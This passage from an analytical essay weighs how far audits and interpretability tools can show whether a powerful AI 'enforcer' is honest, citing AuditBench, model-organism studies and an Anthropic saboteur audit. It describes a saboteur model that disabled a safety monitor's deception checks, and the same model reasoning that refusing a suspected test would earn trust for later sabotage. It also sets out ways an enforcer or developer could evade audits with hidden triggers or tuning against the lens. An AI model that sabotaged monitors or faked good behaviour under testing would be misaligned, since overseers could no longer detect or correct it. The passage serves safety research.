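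| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% | 0.61 |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 0.70 |
| Needed when *L* is 20 | 90.5% | 0.913 |
| Needed when *L* is 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.998 |

The comparison is rough. A community can refuse an enforcer without identifying its secret aim, and raising an alarm is easier than naming the exact problem. But the AuditBench investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

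How sure the community can be after a clean audit also depends on what it believed beforehand. With *d* at 0.9, a community that was already 80 per cent sure the enforcer was honest would be 97.6 per cent sure after a clean audit, while one that began at 20 per cent would reach only 71 per cent. False alarms also weaken the evidence. If the audit flagged a fifth of honest enforcers, a community that began at 50 per cent would reach 88.9 per cent after a clean audit instead of 90.9 per cent. The community still has to be confident that the audited network is the one in control and will stay in force.

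Repeating the audit could help a great deal. If two audits each caught 90 per cent of dishonest enforcers and their misses were independent, clean results from both would raise the belief to 0.990. A third clean result would raise it to 0.999, which would be enough even when *L* is 1,000.

Different methods tend to miss the same things. On the hardest AuditBench models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If 5 per cent of dishonest enforcers could evade every available method, no number of clean audits would raise the belief that an enforcer is honest above 0.952. That would be enough for a community that stood to lose 20, but not for one that stood to lose 1,000.

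### Whether planted aims resemble real ones

These success rates come from audits for aims that researchers deliberately trained into finished models. An enforcer might instead develop an aim gradually during its original training, and that aim could be harder to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easily interpretability tools find a trained-in quirk. They used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food or bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the tools still found a quirk much more easily after some kinds of training than others.

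Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into the developer's own training data than when they added them afterwards. They were usually harder still in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. An enforcer could plausibly acquire an aim in either way, since developers often train new models on the output of older ones.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* offers a possible reason why planted aims are easier to find. The researchers subtracted an original model's weights from those of a version with a planted behaviour, and found that the changes responsible for the behaviour were concentrated in one main direction. An aim that developed throughout training might be more spread out, and the communities would have no version of the enforcer without the aim to compare it with.

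Planting an aim can also make audits look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. They used a gentler method to retrain 80 models from an earlier experiment. Hidden rules tended to become easier to recover with the logit lens, an older relative of the Jacobian lens, in the models whose general abilities improved most. Success rates on planted aims could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody knows how to convert them into a value of *d* for a real enforcer.

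### An enforcer that expects an audit

In January 2026, Anthropic tested its audit procedure on models that made little effort to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman used the results to judge all five models without knowing which were which.

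Bowman classified all five models correctly within two hours. One saboteur had given itself away in a test conversation. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, it changed the code so that the monitor's deception checks no longer detected anything. Bowman was more than 97 per cent sure that each saboteur was trying to harm the company, and less than 50 per cent sure that each harmless model was.

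The AI auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three. It had noticed incriminating behaviour by the other two in individual conversations, but left that evidence out when it summarised thousands of them. Communities should therefore have people read the most suspicious conversations for themselves.

Three successes out of three is also weak evidence for a high *d*. An audit that caught only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty.

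An enforcer would be harder to catch if it expected the audit. In another test conversation, an employee pressed one of the saboteurs to release an AI model without permission. The saboteur refused, but in its written reasoning it had considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing would earn it trust and more freedom to commit sabotage later. If it had learned not to write such thoughts down, the auditors would have seen only the refusal, which looked like good behaviour.

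Treutlein and colleagues suggest testing audits on saboteur models that hide their aims, recognise tests or do subtly poor work. Such tests might not show how well an audit would work on an enforcer more capable than any model available for testing. That enforcer could study published auditing methods and look for aims or triggers they miss. A dishonest developer could also use cryptography to hide a trigger.

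### The sceptics' evidence

Even without deliberate concealment, interpretability tools may add little to what auditors can learn from a model's words. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about up to four of ten facts. In one scenario, the model decided whether to break a safety policy, and its rule could depend on whether anyone was keeping logs. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict others.

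When models explained their rules truthfully, reading the explanations worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that traced each fact's effect on the answer raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that such tools mostly showed which facts the model had read rather than which ones determined its answer. The 80 models that Wang and colleagues retrained came from this experiment, so some of the failures may be due to damaged models.

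In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied surprising behaviour that nobody had planted, such as an odd coding mistake. They collected examples from ordinary model responses, then edited the prompt to see what changed the behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each edit would change it. None of the three tools they gave it for reading activations improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted behaviour.

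A community would similarly want to know whether an enforcer that keeps the rules today would still keep them if nobody could stop it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that activation-reading tools provide only suggestive evidence for causal claims like this one, though they think the tools can still be valuable because nothing else gives evidence about a model's internal states. However, most of the behaviour they studied was simple, and a plan to seize power might leave clearer signs in a network than a coding mistake does.

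### How audits could improve

Optimists can point out that auditors have rarely had everything they might use. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that outside auditors of unreleased models can generally only send prompts and read replies. Communities that built their enforcer together could insist on having the weights, the training data and copies saved throughout training, which would help them find when a suspicious behaviour first appeared. These communities could also test fresh copies of the enforcer thousands of times.

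Anthropic argues that AI inspectors would let audits keep pace with AI development. Besides its investigator, it built an agent that designs tests for a particular behaviour. In 88 per cent of runs, these tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent searched broadly for problems and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although people had to review its many transcripts. A community would also have to trust its AI inspectors, which might share the enforcer's aims if the same developer had built both. Using inspectors from several rival developers would be safer.

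Developers could also design networks to be easier to inspect. One approach is to make most of a network's weights zero, but nobody has built such a network as capable as an enforcer would have to be. Gurnee and colleagues instead trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and the Jacobian lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity". Removing the patterns corresponding to those words undid most of the improvement, so the lens was showing something that affected the model's behaviour.

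But a dishonest developer might use similar training to make the lens show reassuring words while the plan to exploit a community is stored in patterns the lens doesn't cover. An honest developer could cause the same problem by accident, by repeatedly retraining a network until the lens showed nothing suspicious. The communities should therefore keep some of their inspection tools away from the developer and use them only for the final audit.
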